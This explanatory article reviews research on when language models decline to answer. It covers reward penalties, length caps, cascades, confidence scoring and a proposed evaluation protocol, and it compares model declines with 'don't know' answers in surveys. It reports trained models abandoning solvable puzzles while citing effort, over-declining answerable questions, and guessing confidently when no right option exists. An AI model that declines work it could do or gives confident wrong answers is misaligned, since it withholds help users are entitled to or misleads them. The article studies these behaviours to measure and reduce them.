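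The adaptive reward kept more right answers than the fixed penalty and did slightly better at λ = 1, the scoring the fixed penalty was designed for. The fixed penalty did better at λ = 2. On Qwen2.5-7B, it also did better at λ = 1, with 6.8 points to the adaptive reward's 2.1.

The adaptive reward is in effect a milder penalty. If the other seven responses to a question are all answers, abstaining earns +1 only if all seven are wrong. Abstaining and answering therefore earn the same on average when (1 − p)⁷ = p, or when p is about 20%, which was also the break-even point under the old SAT deduction. Break-even rises when more of the other responses are abstentions, but a model trained this way will generally answer when it is more likely to be wrong than right, which may be better suited to trivia games than to medical use.

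The details of the training schedule also affect how often the model abstains. When the first stage used only right-or-wrong scoring, the model completely stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. When trained on easy questions, which it already got right about 90% of the time, the model declined only 0.5% of the test questions. With four responses per question instead of eight, it declined 56.8% and got only 32.2% right. Four attempts are often too few to show that the model can solve a question, so training rewarded it for declining questions it could answer.

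*Honesty Is a Race* cites AWA-RL, a method that adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds, and proposes its own schedule. Training starts with rewards that make attempting an answer clearly better than abstaining, and they become harsher only once the model's accuracy exceeds the new break-even point. The maths model above could begin with a penalty below 2.3. Once its accuracy had risen to 79%, as it did in one of the low-penalty runs, the penalty could in principle be raised to as much as 3.8.

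In the logic task, this schedule worked well. Models that trained first on generous payoffs ended up giving the honest verdict on 78 to 82% of the relevant problems, compared with 20 to 47% for models that trained on the harsher payoffs from the start. There, however, the easy way out was to claim without proof that a statement followed from the facts. The schedule has not yet been tested in the same way with "I don't know" as the easy way out.

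## Does declining save a model work?

Models in the last section learned from penalties to decline in order to avoid errors, but declining may also be the quickest way to finish a task. People get tired and want an interview to end, which is why questions asked late in an interview were useful evidence in the opinion surveys. A language model doesn't tire in that way, but its work can be measured in tokens of written reasoning or, for an agent, in steps and calls to software tools.

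Shorter replies save money for whoever runs the model, but training favors them only if the reward depends on length. A cap creates this dependence by cutting off replies that grow too long, which usually lowers their reward. A length penalty does so by deducting a little for each token. Either could teach a model to decline questions that need a lot of reasoning, including some it would get right.

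### "This is taking too long"

The puzzles about truthful and lying islanders had a limit of 4,096 tokens. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 replies in which their trained models abstained on these puzzles, and sorted them by the reason given. In 59% of the replies, the stated reason was time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long". In 23% it was that the puzzle was too hard, in 14% a logical impasse, and in 5% the number of cases to check.

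The scoring did give these models a reason to stop early, because a reply that overran the cap lost λ/2 points on top of the λ for a wrong answer, while abstaining cost nothing. Suppose a model is sure to be right if it finishes, but has a chance f of hitting the cap first. Carrying on earns (1 − f) − 1.5fλ points on average, which beats abstaining only if

f < 2 / (2 + 3λ).

With λ at 10, the model should abstain if its chance of exceeding the token cap is more than one in 16. A model that kept an exact count of its tokens could do better by working almost up to the cap before abstaining, since tokens below the cap weren't penalized, but a model that can't tell how many tokens it has left has to abstain sooner.

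But the reasons these models wrote down are weak evidence of why they stopped. The prompt offered complexity and the token limit as grounds for abstaining, so the models may just have repeated it. Mohamadi and colleagues also found similar wording whether the abstention avoided an error or gave up a puzzle that less heavily penalised copies often solved. The penalty for overrunning rose from 1.5 points when λ was 1 to 15 points when it was 10, which should have made time and effort a bigger concern, yet the models cited them mostly at the low penalties and cited difficulty more often at the high one.

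The unpenalised copy sometimes wrote the same things and answered anyway. On one hard puzzle it wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong answer, although Mohamadi and colleagues say such language never appears without a penalty. The copy trained with λ at 1 wrote similar things about that puzzle and abstained 70.3% of the time. Training seems to have changed what the model did after writing such a phrase more than whether it wrote one.

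Long reasoning is also a sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. *BARREL* (2025) found that, when five models answered multiple-choice questions, their wrong answers were consistently longer than their right ones, by 136.5% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A model penalised only for errors could therefore learn to give up when its reasoning runs long, and "This is taking too long" would in effect mean that it was probably about to make a mistake.

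Abstaining looks more like a way to save work in one puzzle with seven islanders, which the unpenalised copy always solved. Both that copy and the one trained with λ at 10 first assumed that an islander called Harper told the truth, found a contradiction, and tried the opposite. The unpenalised copy went on to solve the puzzle. The copy trained with λ at 10 wrote that this was getting complicated, cited "the time I've spent", and abstained.

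Mohamadi and colleagues describe this as stopping one step before the solution. More than one step seems to have remained, because the model still had to work out the other islanders. But it had evidently started on an approach that works, and it stopped without finding anything wrong with it.

### Do models write less before they decline?

If declining saves work, declines should take fewer tokens than answers. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They removed a number needed to solve school maths problems. They also made an easier set by attaching the wrong question to a problem, so that a story about cookies might end by asking how many pencils someone has. The table shows average reply lengths for GPT-4o, which has no special training in reasoning, and for three models that do.

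| Model | Complete problems: tokens | Number removed: tokens | Number removed: declined | Wrong question: tokens | Wrong question: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 122 | 96.3% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 581 | 99.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 1,299 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 1,996 | 84.3% |

Nearly every reply to the wrong-question problems was a decline, so their average length shows roughly how many tokens a decline takes. The averages for problems with a number removed don't show this, because they mix declines with made-up answers. OpenAI's o1 wrote 581 tokens on average for the wrong-question problems, compared with 348 to answer complete problems from a harder collection. The reasoning models used more tokens to decline than to answer, while GPT-4o used fewer.

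The reasoning models often identified early that information was missing but continued reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens on the question "What is the value of a?", with no other information, and answered 2.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in newer models. The prompt told the models to abstain and stop as soon as possible if information was missing, but reasoning models from six families still wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They needed at most about a quarter of their text on the unanswerable questions to identify what was missing.

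Tsvilodub and colleagues also timed 83 people, who took about equally long on both kinds of question. This isn't a good test of whether people decline in order to save work, because anyone who called a question unanswerable then had to type out what was missing.

Models also tend to write more when they don't know a fact. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. In Arabic, Google's Gemma 4 12B averaged 1,062 tokens of reasoning on facts it didn't know and 561 on facts it did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210 tokens. A third model, from the Qwen family, wrote about the same amount for both.

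When Llama 3.1 8B lacked the fact needed to answer a question, it declined 51.5% of the time in Arabic and 5.0% of the time in English. Saving work is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because recalling a fact should take about as much work in either language. More likely, training taught the model to decline more often when the prompt is in Arabic.

These findings count against the idea that models generally decline in order to keep their replies short. But most of these declines were correct responses to unanswerable questions, while lazy abstention concerns questions that a model could have answered. A model could reason at length about a missing number and still give up quickly on a long proof that it could have completed.

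### Does more room to reason reduce declines?

Researchers can also change how much a model reasons. If the model had been declining to save work, making it reason more should turn some declines into correct answers.

Aijaz and colleagues raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, which made it reason about 18 times as long on the Arabic questions (1,499 tokens, up from 82). Right answers rose from 17.9% to 23.8%, but declines also rose, from 1.3% to 2.6%, so the extra right answers replaced wrong answers. The model declined so rarely at low effort that few declines could have become right answers. These figures exclude replies that were cut off for length, which were common at the high setting, so they probably make that setting look better than it was.

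A model that declines often is a better candidate. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash psychiatric cases, some with enough information for a diagnosis and some without. With a budget of 2,048 reasoning tokens, it declined to diagnose 71.4% of the cases that had enough information, about the same as with smaller budgets. A shortage of reasoning tokens therefore doesn't seem to have been the main cause of those declines. However, the model may not have used the whole budget, and it might have got many of those diagnoses wrong if it had attempted them.

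More reasoning can also turn a decline into a mistake. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes a case where the same Gemini model had to recall the amount of a bail bond. With a budget of 256 tokens, it ran out of tokens before settling on a figure and said it didn't know. With a larger budget, it finished its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong answer, so the decline was the better reply as well as the one that took less work.

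*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lacked information, and others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistant models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most.

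As the reasoning budget of one of these models rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more of the answerable maths and science questions correctly, but its abstention rate on the unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. The model often expressed doubt or invented the missing information in its reasoning, then gave a definite answer. The method may explain some of this, because the researchers cut the reasoning off at the limit and made the model start its final answer, which could itself encourage answering.

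No amount of work can answer an unanswerable question, so the lost abstentions had not been a way to avoid work. Their loss is therefore not evidence that models decline less when they work harder, as Krosnick's theory predicts for people. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training caused the drop. In another family of models, abstention fell after the stage of reinforcement learning that scores answers as right or wrong, as one would expect if ordinary scoring teaches models to guess.

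### When harder puzzles get less reasoning

The best-known evidence that models cut their effort comes from puzzles with no decline option. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need at least 255.

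The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy fell to zero. They then began to write less, though most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) had already found that o3-mini's reasoning peaked and then shrank as puzzles got bigger, and suggested a "frustration" effect.

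Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models had learned the method but declined to write out such long lists. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. Lawsen also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those from a revised version of their paper.

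If Lawsen is right that models cut the long lists short, they are doing something close to saving work. The token limit can't be the reason, because at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. But the models may be writing the program from memory, since Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. They also report that on 8 disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. That looks like an ordinary mistake, because a model that was cutting its answer short should have stopped or skipped ahead.

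*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so the length of the list of moves wasn't the whole problem. It reasoned less in total on the larger puzzles, partly because an early mistake ended the attempt. It also reasoned less per request, which the researchers take as a sign that it implicitly recognised the task as hopeless.

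Their other results make that less convincing. When two copies of the model worked on the disks together, they kept writing at length while moving back and forth without making progress. The model also reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs of people, which can take 200 moves, as long as the boat held four. Evidently the model will write a long answer if each step is easy. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar collapse on other puzzles and likewise warns against concluding that models "stop reasoning".

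Even if these models were saving work, they did so by returning wrong or unfinished lists, much as a hurried survey respondent ticks any box, and not by abstaining. They also cut back on puzzles they were failing, where declining would have been right.

### Putting a price on length

Tsvilodub and colleagues came closer to testing this question by training four small reasoning models with a length penalty. A correct response, which meant abstaining if the question was unanswerable, earned 1 point. The penalty was 0.0001 points for each token beyond the first 200 (512 for the largest model), or 0.1 points per 1,000 extra tokens.

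After training with a length penalty, average reasoning fell from 1,055 tokens to 275 on answerable questions and from 1,261 to 243 on unanswerable ones. The models became better at abstaining when they should, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points after the same training without the penalty.

Some of those lost answers could be lazy abstentions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so a quick decline was right more often than not and took no extra tokens. But hasty reasoning also produces mistakes, and we can't distinguish the two from a drop in accuracy. We'd need to know how many answerable questions each version declined, and how many of the declined questions it got right when made to answer.

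The researchers' own method penalizes only what a model writes after it first mentions that information is missing. It shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 3 points. Models trained with the plain penalty were also less flexible. When a prompt said that a task was very important, they added about 100 tokens, while models trained with the targeted penalty added 354 on unanswerable questions and 134 on answerable ones. People in the timing experiment also took longer when a correct response earned a larger bonus, so models have at least a rough counterpart to human motivation.

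### Quitting on purpose

A system can also be designed to stop early. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attached a small network to a language model. After each token, the network uses the model's activations to estimate V, the chance that the finished answer will be right. The designer chooses r, the value of declining, which might reflect how useful it is to pass the question to a person. The system stops as soon as V falls below r.

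Letting the system abandon an attempt at any point works better than deciding before the model starts or at one fixed point, because some attempts go wrong only halfway through. On olympiad maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 normally got 43% right. When the system abandoned 90% of the attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative. This method saved almost as many tokens as deciding at the start.

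That setting leaves about 9 right answers per 100 problems instead of 43, so about 34 of the 90 abandoned attempts would have succeeded. But these abstentions aren't lazy, because the rule doesn't depend on how much work remains. It treats an attempt that needs 50 more tokens the same as one that needs 5,000, if both have the same chance of success.

A lazy rule would subtract the cost of the remaining work. If L is the expected number of tokens still to write and c is the price of each, it would stop when

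V − cL < r.

Suppose r is 0.3 and a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly but loses 0.0001 points per token. If it needs 1,000 more tokens, continuing has an expected value of 0.7, which is above r, so the model continues. If it needs 6,000, the expected value falls to 0.2, which is below r, so the model declines a question it would probably have answered correctly.

Researchers could test whether a model declines questions to save work by adding a length penalty to the test proposed at the start, which compares questions that need long and short responses but that the model gets right equally often. They would train two copies of the model with the same penalty for errors, add the length penalty for only one, and give both a way to decline. If the copy with the length penalty declined more of the questions that need long responses than the other copy did, and answered them correctly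 when made to, the best explanation would be that it declined them to save work.

None of the experiments above does this. Ling and colleagues' models declined more often as proofs got longer, but longer proofs are also easier to get wrong. The islander puzzles come closest, because the training penalized running too long. But Mohamadi and colleagues always set that penalty at one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer, so the two rose together, and the copies that gave up on solvable puzzles could have been responding to either.

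## Ways to offer a decline option without losing good answers

A designer can try to recover a declined answer without knowing why the respondent declined. Interviewers do this by asking again, which survey researchers call probing. Other designs record how sure the respondent is of each answer, ask for a reason, or remove the option to decline. Designers can judge each method by how many right answers it recovers and how many wrong ones it also brings in.

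### Asking again

When someone says "don't know", an interviewer may reply, "Just your best guess is fine". Gallup, the US polling organisation, notes that such probes produce more answers, but that some researchers worry about guessing on factual questions. Consistent with that worry, Sturgis and colleagues found that the best guesses of people who had said "don't know" were no better than chance.

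Answers given after a probe can be poor because the probe encouraged guessing, or because the people who need probing differ from everyone else. Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017) propose a statistical model that separates these two causes in *The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse*. Online forms can probe too. In a web panel experiment, *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers* (2016) found the least missing data, though not necessarily the best data, when the form listed no "don't know" option, let people skip, and politely asked again if they did.

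Mohamadi and colleagues built a similar procedure, called a cascade, from the five copies of Qwen3.5-4B they had trained on competition maths with different penalties for error. Each problem goes first to the most cautious copy (λ = 10). If that copy declines, the problem passes to the next most cautious, and so on until one answers. No copy is told that another has declined, so this is more like asking a second person than pressing the first to answer.

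The last column below divides the right answers that each extra copy adds by the wrong answers it adds.

| Copies used, by λ | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average queries | Right answers gained per extra wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 1.00 | – |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 1.34 | 7.5 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 1.46 | 4.7 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 | 2.9 |
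| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 | 0.5 |

The whole cascade adds 27.1 right answers and 7.2 wrong ones per 100 problems, or about 3.8 right for each wrong. But each copy adds more wrong answers per right answer than the one before. The last copy adds 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones, so using it lowers the score even if a mistake loses only one point. If a mistake loses five points, the cascade should stop after the second copy.

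The rise from 62.9% to 90.0% also overstates the cascade's benefit, because it is measured from a very cautious model. The unpenalised copy gets 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong when asked once. The full cascade gets 1.5 more right and 1.5 fewer wrong per 100 problems, but needs 58% more queries and four more trained models. A cascade also does little better than a single copy trained with the right penalty. When a wrong answer loses one point, the cascade that stops at the λ = 1 copy scores 81.7 points per 100 problems, and the λ = 1 copy alone scores 81.4.

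Asking the same model again worked better on the puzzles about truthful and lying islanders. The λ = 1 copy got 77.5% right on one attempt and declined 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues let it try up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. Wrong answers must have risen from about 3% to 7%, so roughly four in five of the additional answers were right. Many of the λ = 1 copy's first-attempt declines were evidently on puzzles it could solve. The unpenalised copy got only about 88% right, even using the most common of its many answers to each puzzle.

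### Recording how sure the answer is

Researchers can instead ask everyone for an answer and a confidence rating, then decide which answers to count. Graham's *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* suggests that a "don't know" option is already a crude measure of confidence. In one set of questions about two recent presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination, the share of people saying "don't know" explained more than 90% of the variation in how sure the other respondents were.

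Graham explains this with a threshold model, in which people decline when their confidence is too low. If that model is right, a "don't know" doesn't record how far below the threshold someone was, but a rating would. However, the 90% describes differences between questions, so it doesn't show that each person who declined was less sure than each person who answered.

In *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government*, Vidigal (2024) tested a confidence format on 2,161 people. Some answered six multiple-choice questions and then rated their certainty. Others judged whether statements were definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. Half of each group could also say "don't know".

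Women said "don't know" 0.20 times more than men in the multiple-choice format and 0.29 times more in the second format, and both sexes said it more often in the second. Vidigal had expected the second format to shrink the difference between women and men, since unsure people could say "probably" instead. Letting people express doubt evidently doesn't replace letting them decline to answer.

The gap between men's and women's knowledge scores was more stable in the new format, but it was very large. Adding "don't know" to the multiple-choice questions tripled the gap from 0.06 to 0.18, while the gap in the new format stayed at 0.80. If the scoring gives more credit for certainty, it will favour bold people, which is the problem Mondak wanted to remove.

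Mohamadi and colleagues ran the equivalent test on a model, training a copy of Qwen3.5-4B to state its confidence with each maths answer. They rewarded it for being right and for rating its confidence accurately. A typical reward for accurate confidence is 2pq − q², where p is the true chance of being right and q is the stated confidence. This is highest when q equals p. The researchers then counted an answer only if its stated confidence reached the break-even chance for a given penalty, and compared the results with those of the copies trained to abstain.

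| λ | Break-even | Stated confidence: right | wrong | declined | Trained abstention: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Given equally good answers, using perfectly accurate confidence scores to decide when to abstain would lead to the same decisions as ideal trained abstention. In practice, trained abstention scored 1.5 points more per 100 problems than the confidence-based method at λ = 1 and 18.6 more at λ = 10.

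Part of the gap at λ = 10 seems to come from the model rounding its stated confidence. Its results hardly change between thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it rarely states a confidence in that range. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% removes almost half of its right answers. Many of those probably had a stated confidence of 90%, just below the 90.9% cut-off. About 92% of the answers lost at this step were right, so they were worth giving. Counting them would add about 6 points, though trained abstention would still lead by about 12.

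Stated confidence has a practical advantage that these scores don't measure. The same model works for any penalty because the designer only has to change the confidence threshold, whereas trained abstention needed a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

A third way is to train a separate model to judge the answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions. One system asked the model whether its answer was true and showed the answer only if the probability of "True", adjusted using 500 other questions, was high enough. The other system used a copy of the model trained on 8,000 of the model's past answers to predict which answers were right.

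Averaged over two confidence thresholds (65% and 85%), the first system answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. The trained judge raised the share answered to 30.9% and lowered the error rate on those to 14.5%. This increased the number of right answers per 100 questions from about 16 to 26, with no more wrong ones. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the first system had answered only two of 2,000 questions.

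The judge still withheld many good answers. The untrained model got about 45% of the questions right and 34% wrong when free to answer or decline. The judge also transferred poorly to real search queries, where 43.0% of the answers it let through were wrong and the system scored slightly lower than if it had declined every question.

Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model to abstain, but the results varied too much between runs to show a reliable gain. Their training was short, with 504 questions per run, so this result doesn't contradict Mohamadi and colleagues' success in training abstention on maths.

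### Asking for a reason

Krosnick expected people to think harder when they have to justify themselves, which was the reason for comparing secret and spoken votes. A form could likewise ask anyone who ticks "don't know" to say why. This would make declining more work than answering, so it should discourage people who decline to save effort. But it might also push people who really don't know into making up an answer.

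In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward that depends partly on how well it explains its abstentions. When a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. When the question can be solved, the model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know". Like the adaptive rewards described earlier, this penalizes abstaining when an answer was possible.

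Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a question if it is solvable. A bare "I don't know" then scores better on average than an answer only if the model is at least 83% sure that the question can't be answered. If the model can also name what is missing, it needs to be only 60% sure. The scheme therefore favours declines that give a checkable reason.

The training also discourages one kind of honest decline. When a model correctly identifies a question as solvable but can't solve it, guessing is the better strategy, because a wrong answer loses no points and "I don't know" loses one. In effect, the model learns to use "I don't know" to mean "this can't be answered".

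The table shows what happened when Liang and colleagues left out parts of the training.

| Version | Solvable: right | Solvable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for declining solvable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
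| No reward for the reason | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The penalty did the most to protect good answers. It cut mistaken declines from 36.2% to 20.4% and raised correct answers by 11 points, but the model also recognised fewer unanswerable questions. The reward for reasons improved the explanations by about five points, which made declines more useful to the reader, but mistaken declines were slightly more common with it.

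Per 100 solvable questions, even the full version got 10 fewer right and declined 20 more than a model trained without unanswerable questions. It lost about 52 right answers for every 100 extra declines, similar to the losses in Ling and colleagues' logic puzzles.

Asking for reasons in the prompt, without any training, is less dependable. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested whether models could tell when something's absence from a set of records proved a negative answer and when it left the answer unknown. Asking the models to certify their conclusion or check their own work had different effects on different models. Encouraging them to abstain reduced unjustified negative answers but produced more unjustified "unknowns".

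### Removing the option

Removing the decline option recovers real answers when most of the people or models who would use it have an answer to give. That was largely true of well-informed people in the opinion surveys, but it is less likely when the subject is obscure, because someone who has never heard of a brand, for example, has no image of it to report. In an experiment with about 2,000 people, *Including Don't know answer options in brand image surveys improves data quality* (2014) found that people mostly used "don't know" when they couldn't answer, rather than as a quick way out.

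George Washington University's *Poll Respondents Lack Confidence in False Beliefs* describes later work by Graham, which found that people who endorse a falsehood in a poll are usually guessing. A poll that neither measures confidence nor lets people decline to answer would count those guesses as beliefs.

For models, the worst case is a question whose right answer isn't on the list, because without a way to decline, any answer they pick is wrong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) took 500 US medical exam questions and 490 from African medical schools, and deleted the right option from half of each set. Five models were told to pick the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. On the altered US questions, they still picked an answer between 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. The range was almost the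 same for the African questions.

A stricter prompt reduced wrong answers. It told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident, and added that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". On the US questions, the share of wrong picks by xAI's Grok 3 fell from 75% to 29%, but it also got fewer of the unaltered questions right. For the other four models, the average fell from about 70% to 52%, which left about three quarters of their wrong picks, while accuracy on unaltered questions dropped by only about one point across the two sets.

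Handler and colleagues didn't check whether the models knew the deleted answers. A model that doesn't know the right diagnosis can't tell that it is missing, and the prompt's request for the "best" answer may have encouraged it to choose the next most plausible one. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, controlled for knowledge by using only maths questions that a model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs. They then deleted the right answer, told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and warned it of a one-point penalty for choosing one anyway.

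The nine models still chose a wrong option on 8.6% to 45.5% of these questions, including 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Lack of knowledge explains some of the wrong picks in the medical study but probably not all, since models sometimes pick a wrong option even on problems they can reliably solve.

In Kim and Jung's tests, an instruction to abstain reduced wrong answers more than a larger penalty did. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time. Telling the model to abstain if no option was valid lowered that to 9.1%. Raising the announced penalty from half a point to two points left the rate at around 10%.

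### A protocol for evaluators

Evaluators learn more from comparing a model's decline rates when the right answer is listed and when it isn't than from a single decline rate. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, using eight recent models and 194 questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Every question had four ordinary options and one for abstaining. The right-answer figures below are approximations calculated from the published scores.

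| Model | Answer listed: right | Answer listed: declined | Answer deleted: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Across all eight models, deleting the right answer raised the decline rate by only 5 points on average. Astra declined nearly as often when the right answer was there as when it was missing, so its high rate in the last column doesn't show that it is good at noticing missing answers. If half the questions in a test had no right answer, 54% of Astra's declines would be justified, compared with 50% for a model that declined at random.

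Yet Astra may have had good reason to decline. When the correct answer was among the options, about 92% of the answers it gave were right. Terra answered everything and got 52% right, but after correction for guessing it knew only about 36%, close to the 34% that Astra got right. No run without the abstention option is available to test this. If Astra would only be guessing on the questions it declined, it should get about 16 more right per 100 questions in such a run. A much larger gain would show that it had declined questions it could answer. The answer key also needs checking, because models wrote the questions and no Arctic specialist reviewed them.

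An evaluation that avoids these gaps needs four steps:

1. Ask every question with and without the decline option, each time in a new session, and change nothing else. If one version says that every question has an answer, the other should too. Repeat both versions several times, because some models change their answers even when the option isn't the cause.
2. Ask a third version that keeps the decline option but deletes the right answer or a fact needed to find it. This catches models that never decline. The first two versions catch models that always do.
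3. Find the questions the model declined, and see how many it got right without the option. Correct that share for guessing, using a measured guessing rate where possible, such as the model's score when the necessary information is missing.
4. Report over-abstention and wrong answers separately, along with coverage and conditional accuracy, so that readers can apply whatever penalty suits their own use. Check some of the "wrong" answers by hand first. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 answers that their software had marked wrong, 40 turned out to be right.
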